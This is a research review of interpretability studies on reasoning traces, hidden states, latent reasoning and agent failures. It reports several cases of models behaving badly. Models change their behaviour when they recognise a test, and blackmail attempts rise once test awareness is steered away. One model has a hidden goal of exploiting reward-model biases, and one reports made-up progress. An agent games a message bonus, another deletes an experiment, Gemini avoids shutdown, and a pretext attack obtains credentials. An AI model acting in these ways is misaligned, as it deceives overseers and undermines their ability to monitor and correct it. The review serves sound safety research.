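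Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* also covers test awareness. Tim Hua, who had worked on steering models against test awareness, reports that Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Opus 4.5. The vectors again made the model mention tests less often, but this time they had little effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its tests and had instead used ordinary conversations that offered an easy but unethical solution. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

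That is encouraging if the steering worked. Hua would have been more confident if Anthropic had reduced mentions of testing to zero, perhaps by steering at several layers instead of one. Another commenter doubted that this would help, because a vector might stop the model from mentioning tests but not from recognising them. A larger model may also be better at recognising a test without saying so. Neither Hua nor the commenter could check this from the responses alone, so finding no change after steering is harder to interpret than the increase in Sonnet 4.5.

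Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes tests in "unusual and extreme scenarios", which a capable model is most likely to recognise as artificial. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, also in 2026, combined behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of its system card. One behavioural test checked whether the model favours its own family by asking it to rate transcripts and telling it that Claude had written some of them. The label raised its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The researchers could test for this bias by changing the label and comparing the ratings, without looking inside the model.

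## Hidden states compared with written reasoning

Rewording a prompt or changing a label can show what a model responds to, but not how much of its computation appears in its written reasoning. Researchers who focus on written reasoning will miss whatever the model leaves out. To find out how much that is, they can intervene on hidden states, the activation vectors a model computes for each token, and compare the effects with the text. They also need to know whether findings from models without reasoning training apply to models with it.

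### What reasoning training changes

Google DeepMind summarized its backtracking study as showing that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to backtrack. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. Its 2026 version covers nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model built from it, and the summary holds for only some of the pairs.

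In four pairs, developers had trained the reasoning model with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In another four, they had used distillation, which trains a model to imitate the traces of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek's R1. The ninth reasoning model, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted the reasoning into categories. They averaged each sentence's activations and trained very small sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the averages. The SAEs they used had 5 to 15 features, and a language model named each feature after reading example sentences. Large SAEs often learn different features when researchers retrain them from a new random starting point, and an earlier study found that only about 30% matched. For one of these small SAEs, 93% of the features matched across five runs. An SAE can therefore be a fairly stable tool for studying traces if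 researchers apply it to whole sentences and limit it to a few categories.

Next, the researchers looked for a steering vector in the base model for each category. They ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the tokens where the two models predicted different continuations. They then trained the vectors to push the base model towards the reasoning model's continuation.

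Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. If both predict the same next token, the base model continues as normal. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers:

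$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and the hybrid scored 81.8%. The hybrid closed about 60% of the gap between the other two.

Across three sets of maths problems, the average for models trained with reinforcement learning was 76%, although the researchers steered only 5–12% of tokens. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but the four distilled pairs average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. In a control on two of the reinforcement learning pairs, random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the improvement depends on the directions the researchers found.

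The 76% figure somewhat overstates the hybrid's performance. The average was about 52% for the two largest models with reinforcement learning on the two harder sets of problems. The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model at every token to decide whether to steer and to choose the category. The result therefore shows that a little steering at the right tokens can bring out useful behaviour in a base model, but it doesn't show that the base model could reason this well alone. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

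If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use each step, researchers can still use much of what they know about how base models carry out those steps. They would need traces to study the new question of why a model chooses a particular step at a particular point. But most trace studies so far have used distilled models. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The hybrids recovered 15–22% of the gap for the first and essentially none for the second. They recovered about 20% for QwQ-32B, so adding reinforcement learning after imitation does not make findings from the base model safe to reuse.

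### A direction that changes its role

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in one of these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. GPT-4o marked the places where the distilled model backtracked. The researchers averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places and subtracted the average over the traces in general. They did this with the distilled model's activations, then with the base model's activations on the same text.

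The base model's direction and the distilled model's direction were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and worked about as well as adding the distilled model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something relevant to backtracking, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking.

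Nobody knows exactly what the direction represents. It does not directly raise the score of words like "wait". It is active throughout the text, including in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it is a poor probe even though it is a good steering vector. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often, but the direction had a clearly larger effect. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking.

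They did not measure how much of the performance gap this direction could recover, but this pair of models was one of those on which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered almost none of it. The two results would both make sense if distillation built a new mechanism that uses a signal already present in the base model. Steering the base model along its existing directions would then do little, because it lacks the mechanism that responds to them.

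Researchers may be able to reuse a direction they found in a base model, but it may not have the same effect in the reasoning model. They can easily check this by adding it to the reasoning model and observing the output. A circuit takes more work to check because they have to test many connections, any of which training may have changed.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a broader change. It treats a trace as a series of switches between a few internal states, which the researchers infer from how activations develop over time. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning training made the pattern of switches more differentiated. The paper concludes that training reorganises the model's dynamics globally. This may be compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction, because a change in timing could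 well look like a global reorganisation when activations are measured over a whole trace. Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into a base model also improved the base model's performance on difficult problems, so here too the base model could already use at least some of what training provides.

### Right answers from failed traces

A reasoning trace can end in a wrong answer even though the model had the information it needed. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on 1,319 grade-school maths problems with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They ran each problem twice, first asking for step-by-step reasoning and then for only the answer. They then copied the residual stream at one token of the reasoning into the same layer at the end of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.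 They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one of the copied states led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model had failed with written reasoning.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tried so many copies. A trace of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 attempts across 16 layers. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, but with so many, it is still easy to find one that works. When the researchers replaced the successful copies with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The content of the hidden state therefore usually matters, but about a fifth of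 the successes may not depend on it.

It is also unclear what the copied state contains. After receiving one, the model often wrote out new reasoning even though the prompt asked only for an answer, so the state may have carried something closer to "work through this step by step" than a solution. The success rates support this interpretation. States from the first quarter of the trace led to the right answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. States at verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states at the numbers going into a calculation. If the states held a finished solution, those from later tokens and numbers would probably work best.

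A more modest conclusion is that the model could often have solved a problem it got wrong. Resampling can show this too, because a model that fails once may succeed on several of the next hundred attempts. The study therefore doesn't establish that a failed trace hides a solution, and it gives little reason to move effort away from traces. Its comparison of correct and failed traces may be more useful. Successful copies were much more common in correct traces, so hidden states might help researchers find where a trace starts to go wrong.

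### Correct answers from invalid steps

The opposite problem, a right answer with wrong reasoning, is hard to measure in ordinary language because a program can't easily check whether each sentence follows from the others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that records which quantities each solution needs. In one problem, the number of organs in a salt marsh depends on how many manatees live there and how many organs each manatee has. The paper's program checks that a trace defines each quantity before using it, calculates it from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity the question asks for.

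They trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems that needed up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. On problems of this length, nearly all its answers were correct and had valid traces. With 23 operations, the hardest level, it answered 58% of the problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong inputs, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed them.

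These correct answers make up about 18% of all the model's answers at the hardest level, and some were probably luck. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and multiplying by zero hides any mistake in the other number. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. The check is also strict enough to reject a trace whose numbers are all correct. In the manatee problem, two quantities equal 21, and a trace that uses the wrong one is invalid.

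Puduppully and colleagues also trained some models on traces that belonged to unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, but they still answered about 82% of problems correctly within the range of the training data. They solved nearly all the short problems, presumably because they could do so without using the trace. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy was only 20%, not much better than always answering zero.

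Another model was trained on traces with about 10% of the text scrambled. None of its own traces passed the check, but it solved 60% of the hardest problems, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. With 30% of the text scrambled, the share solved fell to 28%. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer even when a reader could not accept it as a derivation.

Puduppully and colleagues state that their study does not measure faithfulness, since an invalid trace might accurately record a flawed calculation that happened to work. The models were also tiny and learned only by imitation. Their traces still became less reliable on problems harder than those in training, although the training gave no incentive for concealment. If larger models behave similarly, researchers who validate a monitor on familiar tasks could overestimate how well it works on difficult ones, which may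 be where they need it most.

### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of concepts that a model uses without writing them down. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short introduction to the study, compares the model's unwritten concepts to the brain activity that people can describe and control. The study takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

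The researchers needed a way to read these concepts from the activations. An older method, the logit lens, takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into token scores. This works well near the end of the network, but less well in earlier layers because the layers in between would have changed the vector. The new method, the Jacobian lens, estimates that change. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

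$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector would affect the last layer's vector, and the average covers a thousand ordinary texts. The text stays fixed during the calculation, so no gradient has to pass through a sampled token. The researchers then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ before converting it into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later.

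For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. The success rate was the same for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

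Lindsey and colleagues had already found a step of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with arithmetic that the model later described incorrectly. In the newer study, Opus 4.5 was given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$ and answered 49 directly, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ without writing the calculation down. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

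The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on traces, because the written text was about something else. Larger models tended to be better at representing a concept unrelated to the text they were writing. But the hidden calculations were short, and the model had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while representing another concept. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared among the lens's top 25 at any one point. These limits fit Nanda's argument that a model would have to write down its reasoning for something as complicated as sabotage. They don't establish how much a model could do without writing, because the lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens.

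The researchers also applied the lens to safety audits, one of which reused Lynch and colleagues' blackmail scenario. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of 180 runs and never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). This agrees with Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model.

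In another case, the text was a worse guide. Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It ignored them and reported made-up progress. At a point inside the fabricated results, the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. The response alone looks like an ordinary hallucination. This is weaker evidence than the blackmail result, because the researchers report an intervention in only that one of the six audits of ordinary models.

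The lens also worked on the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 at the start of its responses, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. The lens needs only ordinary text, so it is more realistic for an audit than Anthropic's earlier transcoder, whose training data described the biases. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor with a list of 25 words might not have picked out those two.

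Some computation bypasses these representations. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The researchers warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour just as automatically, and the lens would then miss it.

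The study also contains evidence that written reasoning helps the model solve problems. The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on grade-school maths after removing the ten strongest of these directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that writing down an intermediate result means the model doesn't have to hold it internally. So a model that can take steps without writing them down does not necessarily do all its reasoning that way, and writing is more useful to it on longer problems.

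### Traces that help a different model

If a trace contains useful reasoning, another model should be able to use it without access to the first model's activations. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave traces from three stronger models to four weaker ones. The tasks were competition maths problems from AIME, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and logic puzzles that involve matching people with their attributes.

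With a complete trace, the weaker models performed almost as well as the models that had written it. The average difference was 0.17 percentage points in maths, 0.46 on the multiple-choice questions and 3.63 on the puzzles. On their own, the weaker models solved 16–46% of the maths problems, compared with 70–84% for the stronger models.

However, a complete trace usually contains the answer, so a weaker model could copy it. To separate copying from reasoning, Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and gave the weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. The model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

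When the weaker model had to answer a maths problem immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. In those cases it was building on unfinished work, so the text must have contained something more useful than the final number.

The 88% figure probably overstates how much the trace contributed, because the weaker models could solve some of these problems without help. The logic puzzles are a better test for three of the four weaker models, which could solve only 8–25% of them alone. Models that had to respond immediately needed an average of 83% of the solution's parts before they first answered correctly, while those that could continue reasoning needed 38%.

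The results for the multiple-choice questions are harder to interpret because the models could often rely on what they already knew. Even when the weaker model had to answer immediately, 64% of its first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. A successful transfer on such questions is therefore weak evidence about whether the trace contained the reasoning.

Macar and colleagues found that transplanted traces influenced the same model even without the original hint. Cheng and colleagues show that a different network can also benefit from reasoning in text. Neither result proves that the original model used the text in the same way, since it might have reached its conclusion internally and then written an explanation that happened to help others. But unfinished traces improve performance on difficult maths, which makes it unlikely that the text is only decorative. This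 is probably the best argument here for continuing to study traces.

### When the intermediate steps are vectors

The value of studying traces also depends on whether future models produce readable ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Researchers who build safety methods on traces therefore have to check, for each new model, how much they can still learn from its traces.

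Latent reasoning models could leave no written reasoning to read. Such a model feeds the vector from its last layer into the next pass instead of sampling a token. It repeats this for several steps, then returns to ordinary text for its answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits to the next pass, while a vector consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines two methods for building latent reasoning models. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time during training. CODI trains written and latent reasoning together and teaches the latent version to reach an internal state similar to the written version's just before the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and Llama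 3.2 1B, with six latent steps per question.

The researchers first checked whether the models needed the latent steps. On two sets of logic problems, the models mostly did not need them, giving almost the same answers when the researchers stopped the latent reasoning before its first step. This casts doubt on an earlier claim that Coconut solves such problems by using its vectors to search several paths in parallel. The latent steps did matter on arithmetic, so the researchers tried to decode only the steps from arithmetic problems.

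They mainly used vocabulary projection, which applies the logit lens to each latent vector, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step. A program then searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution, checking that the inputs to each calculation appeared before its result. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords in 10 minutes each and eight sudokus in 5 minutes each. The top tokens at successive steps included 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the total.

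The program found a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. So a simple single-pass tool was enough to interpret many of these vectors.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The models were small, took only six steps, and had learned from written solutions of the kind the researchers were looking for. The arithmetic problems had short, known solutions, and with ten candidate tokens at each step, some matches could have occurred by chance. All the vectors came from the last layer, where the logit lens is most reliable. A frontier model that developed its own way of reasoning over thousands of latent steps might use vectors that don't correspond to words.

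For cases without a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe proposed possible steps, changed the numbers in the question, and checked whether the decoded tokens changed as expected. They could verify a reasoning trace for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. Failure to find a trace could therefore serve as a warning that the answer is wrong, but it would not much help someone investigating why.

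These models don't yet offer a strong reason to give up written reasoning. When the researchers trained models that could reason in either form, written reasoning was 3.5 to 29 percentage points more accurate on arithmetic. A company might still prefer latent reasoning for its speed, or find a way to make it work better at scale.

That would change which tools are useful. Resampling depends on random choices between steps. The latent steps in these two kinds of model involve none, so a hundred runs from the same point would produce the same vectors. Researchers would have to alter the vectors deliberately, as they already do within a single pass. Gradients, however, would work across the latent steps. Single-pass research is therefore a useful hedge against this change, which would make much of the work on traces obsolete.

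## Internal analysis of agents on long tasks

The cause of an agent's mistake may lie many steps earlier, which makes it harder to find with single-pass tools. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several of these tools on one common error, in which a web agent tries to use a button or search box that doesn't exist.

### A search box that was not there

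The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters. It worked on live websites and could take up to ten actions per task. At each step, it received the task, a simplified version of the page, a record of up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. It wrote one sentence of thought and then had to copy an action from the list. Each action included a selector, a string that identifies an element on the page.

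Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as hallucinated if it did not appear in the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were hallucinated. In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not in the list, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

The researchers applied the logit lens at the point where the model begins to name the element. For hallucinated actions, the later layers tended to favour words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", and layer 24 often favoured the Chinese word for "search". The model seems to have selected a general type of action without checking whether the page allowed it.

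A program could label every action by comparing it with the list, so the researchers did not need to pick out a few important steps. Within each step they examined three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector, and the start of the selector's value. They chose these positions based on the format of the prompt and the answer, rather than by searching for where the model makes its decision.

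### Predicting and preventing the error

The researchers trained a probe at each position and layer to predict whether the action would be hallucinated. They measured each probe by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached 0.80.

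Probes at the two later positions did better, even in the first layers. But by then the model had written its thought and the type of action, so these probes may have detected something a reader could also see. Aghzal and colleagues don't compare them with a classifier that reads only the text. The result at the earlier position is more interesting, though it doesn't prove that the model had already decided what to do, because some pages may make this error more likely and a probe could detect that.

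To test for a causal effect, the researchers turned the probes into steering vectors. If $w$ is a probe's list of weights and $\sigma$ lists how much each activation entry varies in the training data, the vector is

$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

where the division is entry by entry and the minus sign makes the vector point towards valid actions. Adding it at layer 17, at the start of the selector, corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and turned 7% of valid ones into hallucinations. At half that strength it corrected 76% and broke 3%. At twice the strength it corrected none and broke 97%. The best vector from the end of the prompt corrected only about 41%.

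The 85% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. The percentages also appear to come from only 41 hallucinated actions, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. If the figures held for every action in the dataset, the share of hallucinated actions after steering would be

$$0.326 \times 0.146 + 0.674 \times 0.07 \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5% instead of 32.6%, and about half of the remaining errors would be new ones.

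An action counts as corrected if it appears in the list, even if it is useless for the task. Aghzal and colleagues do not report whether steering helped the agent finish more tasks. A simple program could also catch all of these errors by checking each action against the list, and then prompt the model to choose again. The steering result is therefore more valuable as evidence about what influences the model's choice than as a way to fix these errors.

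The vector's effect also depended on the layout of the prompt. When the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered format, the same vector corrected 58% of hallucinated actions and still broke 7% of valid ones. A developer who changed the prompt would have to test the vector again and perhaps train a new one.

### No small group of components to repair

The attempt to find a circuit was much less successful. Earlier research had traced some hallucinations to MLP blocks whose output overwhelms what the attention heads contribute. Aghzal and colleagues tested this by multiplying each MLP block's output by ten and adding random noise to each attention head, one at a time. Some of these changes made the model hallucinate, but the hallucinations looked like the output of a damaged model. One selector became a meaningless code with a long row of zeros, whereas a natural hallucination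 was more like "Search make, model, or keyword".

Next, they changed several components at once. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions but broke 2.4% of valid ones, which would lower the overall hallucination rate only from 32.6% to about 31%. This is consistent with the steering result, because a steering vector changes the residual stream directly and can work even when no small group of components is responsible.

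The researchers used activation patching to study cases where the model wrote "Search". They first added noise to one part of the text at a time. Noise in the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. They then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time. The largest recovery was in the last layer, but restoring activations there is close to restoring the output itself, so this reveals little about which layers produced the choice. Restoring the output of a single attention or MLP block recovered at most 0.075. The list clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show what about it leads the model to invent a search box.

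A ready-made SAE did not help either. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. But the test was limited to one layer and judged each feature only by the words it promotes. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that SAEs trained on ordinary text miss concepts that matter mainly to agents, such as keeping track of a goal.

The researchers describe their explanation as partial. They expect similar difficulties with coding agents and robots, based on other researchers' accounts of how those systems fail, but their own experiments cover one small model and one kind of error.

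### Using another model's features to search logs

SAEs were more useful in a study that used them to search for patterns rather than to explain a single action. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed two runs that trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game where seven players compete for territory, negotiate, and sometimes betray one another. Only one run improved the model's play. Together the runs produced 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens each.

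The researchers ran the finished logs through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied an SAE with 262,000 features to its activations. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), a post about the project, describes a sample of 1,800 trajectories from the two runs. The paper's main analysis uses the 900 from the successful run. Because the features come from Gemma, they describe the text Qwen wrote, not the computation that produced it. The method therefore works without access to the agent's weights, but it can't explain why the agent acted as it did.

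To form hypotheses, Yan and colleagues measured how active each feature was in the agent's own text and looked for features that became more or less active during training. A language model described the most promising features and rated how interesting they were, and a further step grouped similar features. One group concerned Napoleon and imperial titles, which the agent, playing France, mentioned more often later in training.

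For comparison, they had language models summarise the logs. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each trajectory to about 10,000 tokens and then summarised each training batch. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. In a second test, three language models received two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and labeled each as early or late, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. Volunteers then did the same task.

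| Test | Grouped SAE features | Single SAE features | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Developers' rating for clarity (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Hypotheses that significantly helped the language models | 90% | 45% | 21% |
| Hypotheses that improved volunteers' accuracy | 7 of 12 | – | 1 of 6 |

Grouped features did better than summaries at dating excerpts, but experts slightly preferred the summaries. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which favors features because they pick up wording. Summaries tend to describe strategy over a whole game, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, and a short excerpt may contain no sign of it. In another of the paper's comparisons, summary hypotheses raised the language models' accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on average, and feature hypotheses by 7 to 8. These results don't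 establish that SAEs are better overall.

The volunteers' results are also noisy, with only about eight answers for each hint. Some hints made the volunteers less accurate. Telling them that the agent used more foreign languages later in training lowered their accuracy by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no foreign language.

Yan and colleagues then added ten hypotheses from the grouped features to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.2 to 43.65. They report a clearly significant difference ($t = 2.91$), but that value is consistent with 20 games per condition, and they describe running only ten. With ten games each, $t$ would be about 2.1, which is borderline. They did not test the hypotheses from summaries this way, so the experiment can't show which source gives better advice.

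Their most useful discovery may be an unexpected side effect of training. The reward included a small bonus for each message sent, and the agent learned to send duplicates. While investigating the features associated with this behavior, the researchers noticed that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors.

A classifier using the features also distinguished the successful run from the failed one three batches before their rewards diverged. The main sign was whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. However, the researchers trained the classifier on two runs whose outcomes they already knew, so this result isn't evidence that the method could predict the failure of a new run.

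Google DeepMind's team used language-model graders instead of SAEs to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, and found unusual expressions of emotion, awareness of being tested, and other odd behaviour. The team considers these transcripts a good place to look because any habit that reinforcement learning strengthened should have appeared in some of them. It does not say how often the graders were right or what they missed.

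### Finding the first mistake in a run

Such a search can find strange behaviour, but an investigator also needs to know where in a trajectory it began. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using only the written record. They collected 2,518 trajectories, some of them 200 steps long, in which agents repaired software, worked at a command line or analysed biological data.

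Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They defined it as the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from a solution. Their agreement on its location was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled disagreements.

Language models were much worse at this. The best of six judges found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, the best scores rise to 49% and 54%. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the human labels and report that it located mistakes better than the large judges.

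Scout also improved the agents' results by choosing one of several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rate was 78.0%, only slightly above the 76.8% of the best single agent in the comparison. The researchers did not test how much an agent would improve if its first mistake were corrected and it continued from there.

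The human labels also don't show whether a mistake was decisive, since agents solved the task in 343 runs despite a marked mistake. Researchers would have to resample from the marked step with a different action to find out.

The first mistake may also be the wrong step to examine for safety. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and still passed its task. An audit by language models found 65 unsafe actions across the trajectories, and human annotators had labeled 54% of those steps as correct. A search for the cause of task failure would miss many of these steps, so investigators need to search for harm directly.

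### Trajectory analysis first, internal tools second

These studies suggest a two-stage procedure, although none carried out both stages. Researchers would first use the trajectory to choose a few moments, then examine the model's internals at each one. Google DeepMind's team has suggested the same order for choosing key forward passes in a maths trace.

The first stage starts with a search of many trajectories that takes little compute. Language-model graders can flag suspicious actions, and SAE features can reveal changes that nobody thought to ask about. For each event, a judge then estimates the step where it began. Investigators should consider the steps around that estimate, since the best judges were within three steps of the correct one about half the time. They can then rerun the agent from each of these steps to see which ones change the outcome.

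For the CarMax task, this would mean restoring the page where the agent tried to use a search box and making it click "Shop" instead. If the agent then found the car in most reruns, the hallucinated action probably mattered. If it failed just as often as before, the problem would be elsewhere, and studying that action in detail would waste effort.

In the second stage, investigators apply patching, probes and steering to the forward passes where the agent generates its next thought, selects an action and specifies the action's target. If an intervention improves the action, investigators should let the agent finish the task, because a better action at one step does not guarantee a better final result.

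The second stage isn't always necessary. Reading the traces and changing the instructions was enough to explain why Gemini avoided shutdown, at least in that environment. Internal tools are more useful when the text doesn't settle an important question, such as whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test without mentioning it.

Google DeepMind's team proposes automating some of this work. Probes could check all of a model's activity. If a monitor flagged something, an investigator agent could run experiments to find the cause. These agents might be expensive, but they would run rarely and cost less than human investigators.

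Building a fair comparison is hard even with a well-chosen step. Aghzal and colleagues tried to turn valid actions into hallucinated ones by removing the chosen action from the list, but this worked only 38% of the time. One step later, the original agent and the altered one chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and were often on quite different pages. Researchers can compare activations where the two runs separate, but soon afterwards any difference could be due to the different pages.

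### Causes spread over many steps

About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. In those runs, a judge that has to name one step would give the second stage an arbitrary step to examine.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to represent such cases in a set of 1,351 trajectories. They labelled one main cause for each action they wanted to explain and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of other contributing steps. In one example, a user builds a pretext over several messages before getting the agent to access credentials. The main cause was usually a few steps before the action, but in one case it was 23 steps earlier.

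One of the methods they tested reveals the trajectory one component at a time, where a component might be a message or a tool call with its result. It scores component $c_i$ by how much it raises the probability of the final action $y$:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

This method ranked the labelled main cause first in 62% of ordinary task actions, 34% of unsafe actions and 15% of refusals. The labels came partly from language models, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

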